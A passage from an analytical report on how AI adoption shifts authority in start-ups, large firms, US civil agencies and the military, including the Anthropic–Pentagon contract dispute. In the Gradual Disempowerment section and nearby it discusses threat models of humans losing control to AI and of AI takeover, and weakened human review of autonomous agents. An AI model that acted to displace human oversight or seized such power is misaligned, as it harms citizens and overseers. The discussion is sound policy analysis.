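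The difference in size also depends on which firms are compared. HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports that AI start-ups in the Y Combinator sample had about 13 employees on average and conventional ones 42, a gap of almost 70 per cent. The gap falls to 25 per cent among similar firms, so differences in industry and age seem to account for most of it. In the wider sample, the gap was 12 per cent.

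AI could make a start-up smaller in two ways, which Kim and Koning call the process channel and the product channel. In the process channel, staff use AI to do their work faster. A company that designs presentations might give its designers AI tools, but people would still have to discuss each order, design the slides and revise them. In the product channel, AI is part of what the company sells, and the customer does part of the work. Customers of the start-up Gamma type in what they want and revise the slides with the software. Gamma has about 30 employees and millions of users.

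The evidence is stronger for the product channel than for the process channel. Firms that built AI into their products had about ten fewer employees than their peers. The gap was widest in services, where AI-native firms were roughly 70 per cent smaller. AI start-ups were also 2.6 times as likely to name tools such as ChatGPT or Cursor in their job advertisements, but firms that named them were not smaller than otherwise similar firms. Job advertisements are a poor measure of the process channel, though, because a firm can use AI every day without mentioning it to applicants.

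Meyer's *The Org Chart Lean Spent Decades Flattening, AI Just Skipped* compares two mental health companies. Legion Health, which built its service on language models, has 28 employees, while Intellect, which relies on human therapists, has 446. The difference may also reflect how many patients each company treats and how ill those patients are.

### Why the study doesn't show that agents removed managers

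The staff records date from January 2025, before large numbers of software developers began using agents. According to Marginal Revolution's *AI-Native Firms* (2026), the results also predate the newest tools. Agents may have made such firms even smaller since then, but they can't have caused the difference already present in those records.

Most of these start-ups also never had such managers. A firm whose software handles customers' requests doesn't need a large support department or managers to run one. The start-ups' experience is therefore weak evidence of what will happen if a company like Block removes managers from teams that still exist.

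AI-native firms also differ in their founders and staff. Burleigh (2026), in *Tech used to be a mecca for young talent*, reports that they cluster in Silicon Valley and that more of their employees are men, have advanced degrees and come from prestigious employers. Experienced engineers may need less supervision whatever tools they use. Kim and Koning describe their findings as correlational because of differences like these.

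Smaller teams could explain part of the flatter hierarchy. The study measures how many of seven seniority levels a firm's staff occupy, and fewer people tend to occupy fewer levels. If 17 employees were equally likely to be at any of the seven levels, they would occupy about 6.5 of them on average, and 13 employees would occupy about 6.1. Real staff aren't spread so evenly, but unless the comparison adjusts for team size, size alone could produce much of a half-level difference.

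An experiment would give better evidence of cause and effect. In *Mapping AI into Production*, researchers told some of 515 fast-growing start-ups how other firms had reorganised around AI. Those start-ups found 44 per cent more uses for AI than the rest. This is good evidence that not knowing where AI would help is part of what holds firms back, but a firm that finds more uses for AI doesn't necessarily need fewer managers.

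Research on established companies comes closer to Block's case. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* cites Ewens and Giroud, who found in a sample of more than 3,100 American public companies that firms had fewer layers of management after adopting AI. It also cites Babina and colleagues, who found proportionally fewer middle and senior employees in firms that invested in AI, whereas Kim and Koning found more senior employees. Both results could be right if established firms remove supervisors while start-ups hire senior engineers who supervise nobody. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) cites other studies in which firms that adopted AI moved people out of routine jobs without reducing their total staff, and predicts that existing firms will adjust mainly in this way. A company that cuts 40 per cent of its staff at once is unusual by that standard.

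### Who controls spending on AI in larger companies

Many established companies have added an executive for AI. IBM's *CEOs are Reshaping C-suite Roles for the AI Era* (2026) found that 76 per cent of the organisations it surveyed had a chief AI officer, up from 26 per cent a year earlier. The job does not bring much formal authority. IBM's *Chief AI Officers See Where AI Creates Value* (2026) surveyed 1,667 executives responsible for AI, and only 18 per cent said they had full control over AI investment decisions. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) adds that 15 per cent had full authority over their organisation's plans for its workforce as AI spreads.

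These executives may still have real authority. A chief AI officer who knows which projects work, and who proposes the next budget to colleagues who have no time to check it, will often get what she wants. But the survey gives some reason to doubt that this happens quickly, because having the best information is less useful when others can put off the decision. Only 29 per cent of respondents said their organisation promptly changed decisions and resources when results showed an opportunity, while 40 per cent said people discussed it but delayed acting.

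Finance chiefs are among those gaining influence. In IBM's *As AI Scales Enterprise-Wide, CFOs Play an Expanded Role in Transformation* (2026), most of the finance chiefs surveyed said their role had expanded to include leading technology or AI strategy. People may exaggerate their own importance in such surveys, but the result is consistent with the rising cost of agents.

IBM also picked out a group of "high-impact" AI executives whose organisations reported better results.

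| | High-impact executives | Others |
|---|---|---|
| AI projects with measurable business results | 63% | 43% |
| AI projects that go from trial to regular use | 49% | 33% |
| Time to extend a successful project across the company | 8 months | 13.5 months |
| Say AI outputs can trigger actions without a person | 96% | 40% |
| Say they stop or cut failing projects even if a senior colleague backs them | 96% | 46% |

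The same executives reported both their methods and their results, and IBM sells AI products and advice, so the table can't show that giving AI more autonomy improves a business. The high-impact group was also nearly four times as likely to say it could quickly pause or redirect an AI system, which may make it safer to let the system act alone. The last row is the most relevant to influence. If the answers are accurate, a senior sponsor can rarely keep a failing AI project alive in the high-impact group, but may still be able to in more than half of the other organisations.

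## US civil agencies and the argument over slow adoption

US civil agencies have to publish a list of their AI uses every year, while companies can choose what to disclose. The lists show reported uses growing fivefold in two years, mostly in a few large agencies, but include little about AI agents. Some people think agencies are adopting AI dangerously slowly, because a government that falls behind AI companies may lose the ability to supervise them. Others worry that a government may stop serving people if it no longer needs them to do its work.

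### What the official inventories count

A 2020 executive order required federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), defines a use as a specific scenario in which AI helps an agency carry out its work or make decisions. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) analyses three years of these lists and draws on interviews with 11 current and former federal employees.

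| Year | Uses reported | Agencies reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | 21 |
| 2024 | 2,133 | 41 |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 41 |

Published growth rates for federal AI use cases in 2025 differ because the total for 2024 changed. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts growth at 105 per cent, based on a first 2024 count of 1,757. PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives a later 2024 total of 2,133, which lowers growth to 69 per cent.

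Some of that growth came from changes in reporting. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, after it started to include research projects. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the total grew by about 51 per cent. Across all agencies, nearly 60 per cent of the listed uses were still in development or on trial and about 9 per cent had been retired, which leaves somewhat over 1,100 in regular operation.

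Five agencies (the health department, NASA, Veterans Affairs, Energy and Justice) account for just over half of all uses. The average large agency reported 211 uses in 2025, up from 114 a year earlier, while the average agency with under 1,000 employees rose from four to five. The largest organisations are pulling ahead, as in McKinsey's survey of companies. Brookings suggests that small agencies have different missions and less money and staff for experiments.

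The number of AI uses an agency reports is a poor measure of how deeply it has adopted AI. A tool that one office is testing counts the same as one that a whole department relies on. Agencies can also report common office uses, such as drafting, summarising and writing code, once for the whole organisation, though these may reach the most people. According to an OMB official, more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least 10,000 employees access to a chatbot in 2025, but this figure doesn't show how many used it regularly.

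### Which uses affect decisions

Agencies must take extra precautions with "high-impact" uses, which made up 445 of the 2025 total. The Biden administration had applied a similar rule to AI that controlled or significantly influenced outcomes affecting people's rights or safety. The Trump administration narrowed the test to AI that serves as "the principal basis" for a decision.

The new test could miss much of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. Suppose an AI system ranks 1,000 tips and an investigator has time to read only the top 50. She decides whom to investigate, so the ranking is arguably not the principal basis for any decision, but it determines which 950 tips she never sees. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had moved out of the riskier category between 2024 and 2025, including similar systems that sort threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of these uses,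 the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

Agencies also interpret the test differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement excluded uses that did not meet it, while Customs and Border Protection counted some uses as high-impact even though the AI was not the sole basis for action. Two offices in the Justice Department gave opposite answers for what appears to be the same tool, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. More than 85 per cent of the operational uses that agencies class as high-impact lack some of the required information about how the agency is managing the risks.

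AI can also help the government's leaders check on the rest of it. An office in the health department uses two tools to find job descriptions and grants that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. Nobody in the White House could read every grant, so the officials who wrote them used to have some freedom over the details. Software that reads them all gives superiors more information, which in Aghion and Tirole's model takes real authority away from subordinates. Supporters can reasonably call this democratic control, since voters elected the president and not the officials. But it also removes a chance for an experienced official to question an order or apply it more sensibly.

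### How much of this involves agents

The published analyses don't show how many of these uses are agents. OMB asks agencies to classify the type of AI, but its instructions contain nothing specific about agents, and Brookings doesn't count them. The nearest figure covers generative AI, which produces text or images and underlies most current agents. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), from the office that audits the government for Congress, found that generative AI accounted for 32 of 571 AI uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 of 1,110 in 2024. Many of these generative AI uses were probably chatbots rather than agents.

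Other evidence suggests that agents are still uncommon in civil agencies. Nextgov/FCW's *From Experimentation to Execution* (2026) refers to barriers "preventing widespread adoption" of agents in its introduction to a June 2026 survey of 200 federal technology managers from defence and civil agencies. Workday, which sells software to the government, sponsored it. By contrast, *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reports that this military supply agency has nearly 200 agents running autonomously.

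Staff cuts may change this. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Agriculture Department, said it was "untenable" to keep a person involved in every AI task because the department no longer had the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wanted agents to "do the work, and then report back to us". This is contingent delegation, as Aghion and Tirole describe it. Rojas would give agents as few permissions as possible and let them run without a person only where the agency had analysed its networks and monitored them continuously. But if an agency has too few people to approve an agent's actions, it may also have too few to read the agent's reports. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection who spoke at the same event wanted to keep people involved.

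### What slows agencies down

Agencies have trouble hiring people who understand AI. Of more than 56,000 technical jobs the government has advertised since 2016, about 1,600 mentioned AI. The yearly number rose to 318 in 2024, helped by a hiring drive under Biden. But from the start of 2025 to March 2026, agencies advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Many of the recent recruits were still on probation, and so easier to dismiss, when the Trump administration began to cut the workforce. Brookings could not establish how many had left.

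Buying AI is slow because the rules are designed for software that rarely changes. Cloud suppliers must pass a security review designed for one large application, and a major change to an agency's system can trigger a new assessment. Agencies that want public feedback may wait six to nine months for permission to send a questionnaire. Budgeting starts a year and a half before the financial year. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, as Anthropic estimates, agents will be able to do tasks more than 20 times as long by the start of that year as when the agency planned its spending. Natalie Buda Smith of the Library of Congress calls AI "more like a utility than a capital investment", but much federal IT funding still works as if agencies were buying equipment.

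Old computer systems and scattered data make it hard to connect an AI system to the records it needs. Managers also have little reason to take risks. Several technologists who had expanded successful trials told Brookings they needed explicit support from a supervisor. Staff may be even less willing to help if they expect the government to use AI as a reason to cut their jobs.

These obstacles may explain why agencies rely on suppliers. Where the 2025 inventory gives details, contractors were involved in about half of the projects not yet in operation but 72 per cent of those in full use. Agencies may be doing more of their newer projects in-house. They may also be able to build a prototype themselves but need a company to run it, in which case successful adoption makes them more dependent on suppliers.

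### Staff who use AI without their employer

An employee with a chatbot on her phone can avoid all these procedures. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, surveyed 3,362 public-sector workers, including teachers and nurses as well as officials. They published the results in November 2026 but collected the answers in March 2025, so the survey covers chatbots rather than agents.

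| Where respondents worked | Number | Had used generative AI at work | Said their organisation had adopted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 845 | 84% | Just over 50% |
| United States | 950 | 70% | 32% |
| Seven EU countries | 568 | 65% | 19% |
| United Kingdom | 999 | 55% | 36% |

The gap was widest in education in the EU, where 86 per cent had used some form of AI but only 22 per cent said their organisation had adopted it. At least 64 per cent therefore had used AI without knowing of any official adoption.

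The levels are probably too high. Esnaashari and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, asked all the questions in English, and didn't adjust the results to match the workforce. The American figure of 70 per cent is far above the 41 per cent that Allen cites for all American workers eight months later. The figure for EU education also rests on only about 230 people across seven countries. But the gap between individual and official use appears in every region, and the researchers had already seen signs of it in Britain in 2023. A sample of keen users could exaggerate the gap, because they would report more use of their own but their employers would be no more likely to adopt AI.

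Most unofficial use seems fairly routine. Over 70 per cent of users wrote emails with it and more than half worked on documents or reports, while direct work with the public was the least common use in every profession. But documents feed into decisions. Suppose a housing officer pastes an applicant's file into a chatbot on her personal account and asks for a summary. It leaves out a doctor's letter, and her manager refuses the application after reading the summary. The manager has formal authority, but the officer's question and the supplier's model determined what he knew. He can't allow for the chatbot's weaknesses if he doesn't know she used it.

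If the applicant appeals, nobody may be able to reconstruct what happened, because the council has no record of the officer's exchange with the chatbot. The officer may also have shared medical details under terms written for private customers. The council cannot correct the fault for everyone, as it could by changing the instructions in an official tool. If 100 officers use the same popular chatbot in this way, its supplier has a small influence over thousands of cases without a contract with the council.

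The officer has also gained some influence, because she can choose how to use the tool without waiting for a manager or an IT department to approve it. She would lose some of that influence if she had to tell people how she uses it, so she has a reason to keep quiet. Colleagues then can't learn from her, and her employer can't find out which uses work.

Written guidance has done little to fix this. Britain published a framework for generative AI in government in January 2024, but only 8 per cent of British respondents said they had heard of it. Nine per cent of American respondents said the same, which suggests that some of the British respondents were guessing. Frontline staff used generative AI slightly more than others but knew less about the rules. Official tools would at least give employers records to check, but official adoption doesn't guarantee accountability, as agencies' missing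 paperwork on high-impact uses shows.

### The case for faster adoption

In *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, argues that slow adoption is itself a danger. The paper begins with evidence that the US government was behind. Private employers' job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and the Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts, leaving civil agencies with only a small share.

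She expects the gap to widen. The shortage of technical staff, the purchasing rules and the old computer systems will remain next year, while companies face competition and often get new models first. Companies that use AI well also earn money and experience that help them use the next version. Finally, a fixed delay matters more when AI improves faster.

Suppose, for example, that companies have agents that can complete one-hour tasks, that this length doubles every four months, and that agencies are always a year behind. Companies' agents can then always do tasks eight times as long as agencies' agents can, but the difference grows from under an hour today to seven hours in a year and 56 hours in two. Unlike the two departments in the earlier example, companies and agencies have no shared ceiling here, so the agencies catch up only if they shorten the delay.

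Vaintrob describes three possible consequences of slow adoption. The government may be too slow to understand problems that AI causes, or to notice when companies take risks. Power may move to organisations that use AI well, including AI companies, which can spend their profits on lobbying and gain leverage as government suppliers. Power may also shift within the government towards the bodies that adopt AI first, because they can take on more work.

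Third, slow adoption may end in a rush. Pressure to automate builds until an event, such as a foreign attack on government computers that embarrasses the administration, makes agencies install within weeks systems they could have tested for years. By then the systems will be more capable and so more dangerous when they fail, and if only one or two companies still make the best ones, the government will have less bargaining power. If agencies adopted early, they would learn the same things more gradually and under less pressure.

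She doesn't recommend adopting everything quickly, because AI could fail in critical services, push other countries into a race, or let whoever controls it subvert government decisions. Her proposals therefore start with measures that make adoption faster and safer, such as hiring technical staff, letting one agency rely on another's security approval, and organising data. She would prioritise the agencies that matter most for managing AI, including those that test it, defend computer networks and control technology exports. She also says safeguards should be easy enough that agencies keep them in a crisis, and qualified staff should be able to take over if an automated system fails.

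She also proposes preparations outside government in case it stays slow. Independent auditors could take on some of its testing, and teams of AI experts could stand ready to join agencies in an emergency. One critic doubted that this would save much time, because an agency would still have to approve an outsider's tool, buy it and train its staff, which are the steps that already make it slow.

The evidence since April 2025 supports parts of this argument. Agencies have adopted more AI than she might have feared, but hiring for AI skills has fallen. Rojas's comments also suggest that agencies can rush to adopt AI without a dramatic crisis, because they have lost the staff who used to do the work. Her link between adoption and oversight is weaker. Regulators know little about Anthropic's research speed mainly because Anthropic holds the data, and an agency with excellent AI agents would still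 need the legal power to demand it. AI would help after a company complied, for example if the agency had only six people to read 100,000 pages.

### Objections to faster adoption, and Vaintrob's replies

Dependence is perhaps the most serious objection. Officials who rely on an AI system every day may hesitate to restrict the company that makes it, because doing so would disrupt their own work. Critics compared this to government's reliance on Microsoft Office, which would be hard to ban even if it turned out to be dangerous. Vaintrob shares the worry, but thinks a government without AI would leave the rules to private companies anyway. In her view, suppliers have the most leverage over a government that has no in-house experts or buys from only one company. That is an argument for hiring experts and using several suppliers, but agencies could adopt a lot of AI without doing either.

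Critics also argued that the US lacks strong AI rules because politicians don't want them, not because officials are incompetent. On this view, better tools would not help, and might make politicians less willing to act. Vaintrob replied that good regulation needs both willingness and competence, that the government is not on course to be competent enough, and that nobody can be sure how willing politicians will be. Her reply has become stronger since the November 2026 elections made AI legislation more likely, because someone would have to enforce it.

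Some critics feared that government contracts would speed up AI development by giving companies more revenue. Vaintrob thought the effect would be small, since private customers spend much more. Another objection was that governments often act against their citizens' interests, so making them more effective isn't always good. She agreed this was a concern but thought that having almost no effective government oversight of AI would be worse.

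A critic also pointed out that she had offered no evidence that gradual adoption is safer than sudden change. She would welcome more research but remains fairly confident that it is safer. Factory owners who installed motors gradually had time to discover better layouts, which somewhat supports her view. But she admits that a slow start can also make people comfortable with a technology before they understand its risks.

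### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the objection that governments don't always serve their citizens, and argues more broadly that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system seeking power. It would be enough for AI to become a better or cheaper alternative to people in most roles, including work, decision-making and companionship.

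They argue that institutions have served people partly because the institutions needed them. A government needs workers to pay taxes, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out its orders, and all of them can refuse. Voting matters as well, but governments may have extended and kept the vote partly because they depended on the voters. If AI does the work, governments lose this reason to care what people want. Competition makes it hard to stop replacing people with AI, because an organisation that keeps people in roles where AI performs better falls behind one that doesn't. Changes in one area also affect others, for instance when companies that no longer need many workers use their profits to influence politics.

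If a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from wage taxes, a policy that puts a tenth of workers out of a job costs it 8 per cent of its revenue. If AI later produces most of the country's income and wage taxes supply only 10 per cent of revenue, the same policy costs 1 per cent. Elections may still prevent the policy, but the finance ministry has much less reason to object. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since they too can fund themselves without taxing most of their citizens' work.

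An agency director who wants to cut off benefits unlawfully needs hundreds of caseworkers to go along with it, and some will object, delay or tell a journalist. If AI agents process the claims and ten people supervise them, she has far fewer people to persuade. The agents could also refuse unlawful instructions, but only if whoever trains and configures them wants them to.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that gradual disempowerment is not really a separate danger. It finds no version of the story that meets three conditions: it doesn't rely on misaligned AI (systems that don't do what people want), it ends with all humans losing power rather than a few gaining it, and it is as plausible as an AI takeover or a coup that uses AI. The essay argues that if AI systems served their users faithfully, people could ask them for warnings and advice, and that citizens who owned shares in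 the new economy, or whose governments taxed AI, could stay rich without working. It accepts that a version with partly misaligned AI is distinct and might be plausible.

Defenders of the paper reply that an AI system can do exactly what its owner wants and still make things worse for everyone else. Many systems will serve ministries and companies, whose aims match the public's less closely than they seem to. A citizen's own AI adviser might tell her she was losing influence but be unable to do much about it. Taxes and share ownership would also depend on laws that people need influence to keep. Replying to a commenter, one of the paper's authors acknowledged that it should have explained the connection with AI takeover better, and said gradual disempowerment matters partly because it makes a takeover more likely. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, finds the argument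 convincing but knows of no good solution.

The critics seem right that a few people would probably gain power before everyone lost it. In the benefits example, power moves from the caseworkers to the director. But for citizens who depend on those benefits, it makes little difference whether the cause is called disempowerment or concentration of power. The claim that elections and courts depend so heavily on the government's need for workers is a weaker part of the argument. Brookings notes that a badly automated system in the Netherlands caused hardship that helped bring down the government. People could still punish the state for automating badly, but the state still needed their work at the time, so the case doesn't show what would happen once it no longer did.

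### Where the two arguments conflict

Vaintrob wants agencies to have enough AI to keep up with companies, while Kulveit and colleagues worry whenever the state stops needing people in a role. These positions conflict most directly when agents replace staff who make decisions about citizens. If a benefits office replaces 450 of its 500 caseworkers with agents, it becomes faster and gains experience with the technology, but it loses most of the people who could refuse a bad order or run the service when the system fails.

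The two concerns conflict much less when AI does work that nobody was doing. An agency can use AI agents to test new models or search companies' safety reports for contradictions without dismissing anyone, and this makes it better able to supervise those companies. The benefits office could keep its caseworkers and have agents look for applicants it had wrongly refused. Vaintrob also suggests systems that find waste or corruption and report it to congressional committees, which would help elected representatives oversee the agencies. Adopting AI first in testing and oversight would therefore address much of Vaintrob's concern without adding much to the other.

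An agency that tests a company's model with agents from the same company could miss faults that the model and agents share, so it would do better to use a competitor's agents or its own. Tools that check whether officials follow the rules can also help a president find officials who disagree with him. Whether oversight tools protect citizens depends on who receives the results. If the results go only to the top of the executive branch, the tools do little for Congress, the courts or the public.

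Money makes this order of adoption hard to follow. Replacing caseworkers saves on salaries in the first year, whereas testing AI models and rechecking refused claims cost extra. An agency that has already lost staff will find the savings easier to justify and will struggle to keep the trained people Vaintrob wants as a backup. Congress could change this by funding oversight work separately and requiring agencies to keep enough staff to run essential services if an AI system fails or its supplier withdraws it.

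## The US military: adoption by order and disputes with suppliers

Civil agencies usually choose their own AI tools and take months to buy them. In December 2025 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave about three million people access to one platform on the same day. By September 2026, more than two million of them had used it in a single week. Over the same period the department was removing the products of Anthropic, a supplier that had refused to allow two uses of its models. The dispute is a rare test of how much influence a company gains when a public institution depends on its AI.

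### GenAI.mil: who has access, who uses it and what it affects

The platform, GenAI.mil, opened on 9 December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. Google Cloud (2025) said the platform would serve 3 million civilian and military staff. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, in a memorandum, approved it for sensitive but unclassified information and suggested using it for research and writing documents. An official article from Joint Base San Antonio describes posters around the Pentagon and an email in which Hegseth urged everyone to start using the platform.

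Officials reported that the platform grew from 80,000 users at launch to 1.5 million six months later (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). In September the department's top AI official said it had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). About half a million users were "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). This would be about two thirds of the staff with access using the platform that week, and about a sixth using it heavily. The true shares are somewhat lower because contractors also have access.

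Constantin describes the 1.5 million as daily users, but Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, gives the same number without calling them daily users. The June figure more likely includes people who had tried the platform a few times, since officials counted only half a million power users in September.

If adoption follows a logistic curve, a rise from 80,000 to 1.5 million out of 3 million implies a pace that would take it from 10 to 90 per cent in under eight months. At its recent pace, AI use among American firms would take about nine years to make the same 10-to-90 rise. The comparison favours the department because approval, purchasing and installation had already been completed under the order, whereas each firm has to do these itself.

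These counts also mix chat with agents. The launch announcement promised "intelligent agentic workflows", as quoted in CDO Magazine's *US Department of War Launches GenAI.mil Platform with First Frontier AI Capability* (2025), and the Defense Logistics Agency already runs some agents autonomously. But an officer who gives an agent a week's work counts as one user, the same as an officer who asks Gemini to shorten an email.

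Evidence about decisions is mostly anecdotal. Hale says officials boasted of using the platform to write reports to Congress, which relies on such reports to supervise the department. If an official sends a draft without checking it, an error could mislead both the official and the legislators. Fox News reports that the military has also confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict with Iran, while saying that people make the final decisions. That assurance covers only formal authority, because a tool that ranked possible targets would determine which ones an officer never considered, as with the investigator's ranked tips.

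### What an order speeds up and what it leaves undone

If 50 military commands each bought their own chatbot, and each purchase took four months of a contracting officer's time, the total would be more than 16 years of work, most of it duplicated. A central purchase avoids this and gives small units the same tool as large ones. It also avoids the delay AT&T's headquarters faced in persuading its regional managers.

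An order does not make security testing much faster, though. The department already had contracts with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic when GenAI.mil opened (Vincent, 2025). In June OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join the platform in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). xAI's Grok joined at the same time (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). Staff had waited almost nine months for a second supplier.

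An order also can't reorganise the work. If a unit's reports need five signatures, they will still need five after Gemini starts drafting them. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has set up a task force to help units change how they work, and Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*, reports that it is streamlining work in units such as the 82nd Airborne Division. This is slower than opening accounts, because someone has to learn how each unit operates. Units that buy their own tools tend to start with a problem they want to solve, whereas a unit that receives a tool by order may start with a target for the number of users.

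Central offices have gained control over standards. The Department of War credits the launch to a team in its research and engineering office, while Google Cloud says the digital and AI office selected Gemini. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use", so contracting officers can no longer accept a supplier's restrictions in return for a better model. The effect on budgets is less clear. Units with a free central tool will find it harder to justify paying for another, which should move money towards the centre over time, but it is impossible to tell from user counts whether this has happened.

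### The two uses Anthropic would not permit

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail how their relationship with the company broke down. Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic, but neither side disputed most of the facts she set out.

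In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the department asked for the right to put it to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

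The department objected mainly to a company having any say. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that his concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power". Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the department, argues similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier whose AI is critical to a mission creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. This argument is serious because voters choose the president and can't remove Amodei, and a commander with five suppliers might have to remember five lists of forbidden uses. But a company that declines to sell on certain terms is not commanding the military, provided the military can buy elsewhere.

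Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had also wanted to approve operations. He later said that at a December meeting, its leaders had told the department it could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a restriction. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. If the company did offer to consider exceptions this way, the arrangement would have given it more influence than a fixed rule, because it would have decided individual cases during an operation.

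Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would either exclude it as a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Together, the threats treated Claude as both dangerous and essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth said that no military contractor could do business with the company.

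Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The department's rules require its under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk first, but the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic. On 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

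Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two laws. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the dates of the Washington case.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the exclusion | Defence purchasing law from 2010 | Federal supply chain law from 2018 |
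| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the exclusion |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the department, by two judges to one |

Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Michael had warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the evidence showed that Anthropic can't access a model once the department has installed it, and the government's lawyers then argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Their only remaining argument was that the department could not trust the company.

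The appeals court majority was more willing to defer to Hegseth, holding that the department "had ample support" for seeing a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority had stressed how unpredictable AI models are, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. Unpredictability alone would justify excluding every AI supplier, so in practice the ruling lets the secretary exclude the one he distrusts. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that this gives him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

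On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. The exclusion under the 2018 law stands in the meantime. Even if Anthropic wins, Lin's ruling leaves the department free to choose another supplier, as long as it does so lawfully.

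### How much influence the supplier had

Anthropic's restrictions did not survive a direct challenge, although they had applied to the department for about two years without causing trouble, which could have looked like influence. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. By 10 September, 90 per cent of the department's classified AI work had left Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*), and the rest was due to follow by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Replacing a supplier embedded in secret systems took about seven months, slightly longer than the deadline but much less than most government computer projects take.

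Several things made this easier. The department had contracts with four suppliers, which supports Vaintrob's view that companies have most leverage over a government that buys from only one. Anthropic's restrictions were only written terms, since it could neither see how the department used Claude nor block a forbidden use. Anthropic also replaces its models rather than updating them, so the department has to test each new version. Some of the work of moving to a competitor would therefore have been needed for the next Claude anyway.

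A supplier's conditions are likely to hold when accepting them costs the customer less than switching. Suppose the conditions rule out uses worth $30 million a year to the customer, and switching would cost $100 million. A customer that expects to keep the system for two years would lose $60 million under the conditions, so it should accept them. One that expects to keep it for five years would lose $150 million, so it should switch. The department also had a reason to spend more on switching than this calculation would justify, because giving in to one supplier would have encouraged others to make demands.

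Anthropic kept some influence. In his order, Trump allowed six months for the phase-out and demanded the company's help, under threat of prosecution. Three days later, the health department was telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", so it apparently had no complete list of what relied on Claude. Without such a list, an institution can't judge how far it is worth resisting a supplier's demands.

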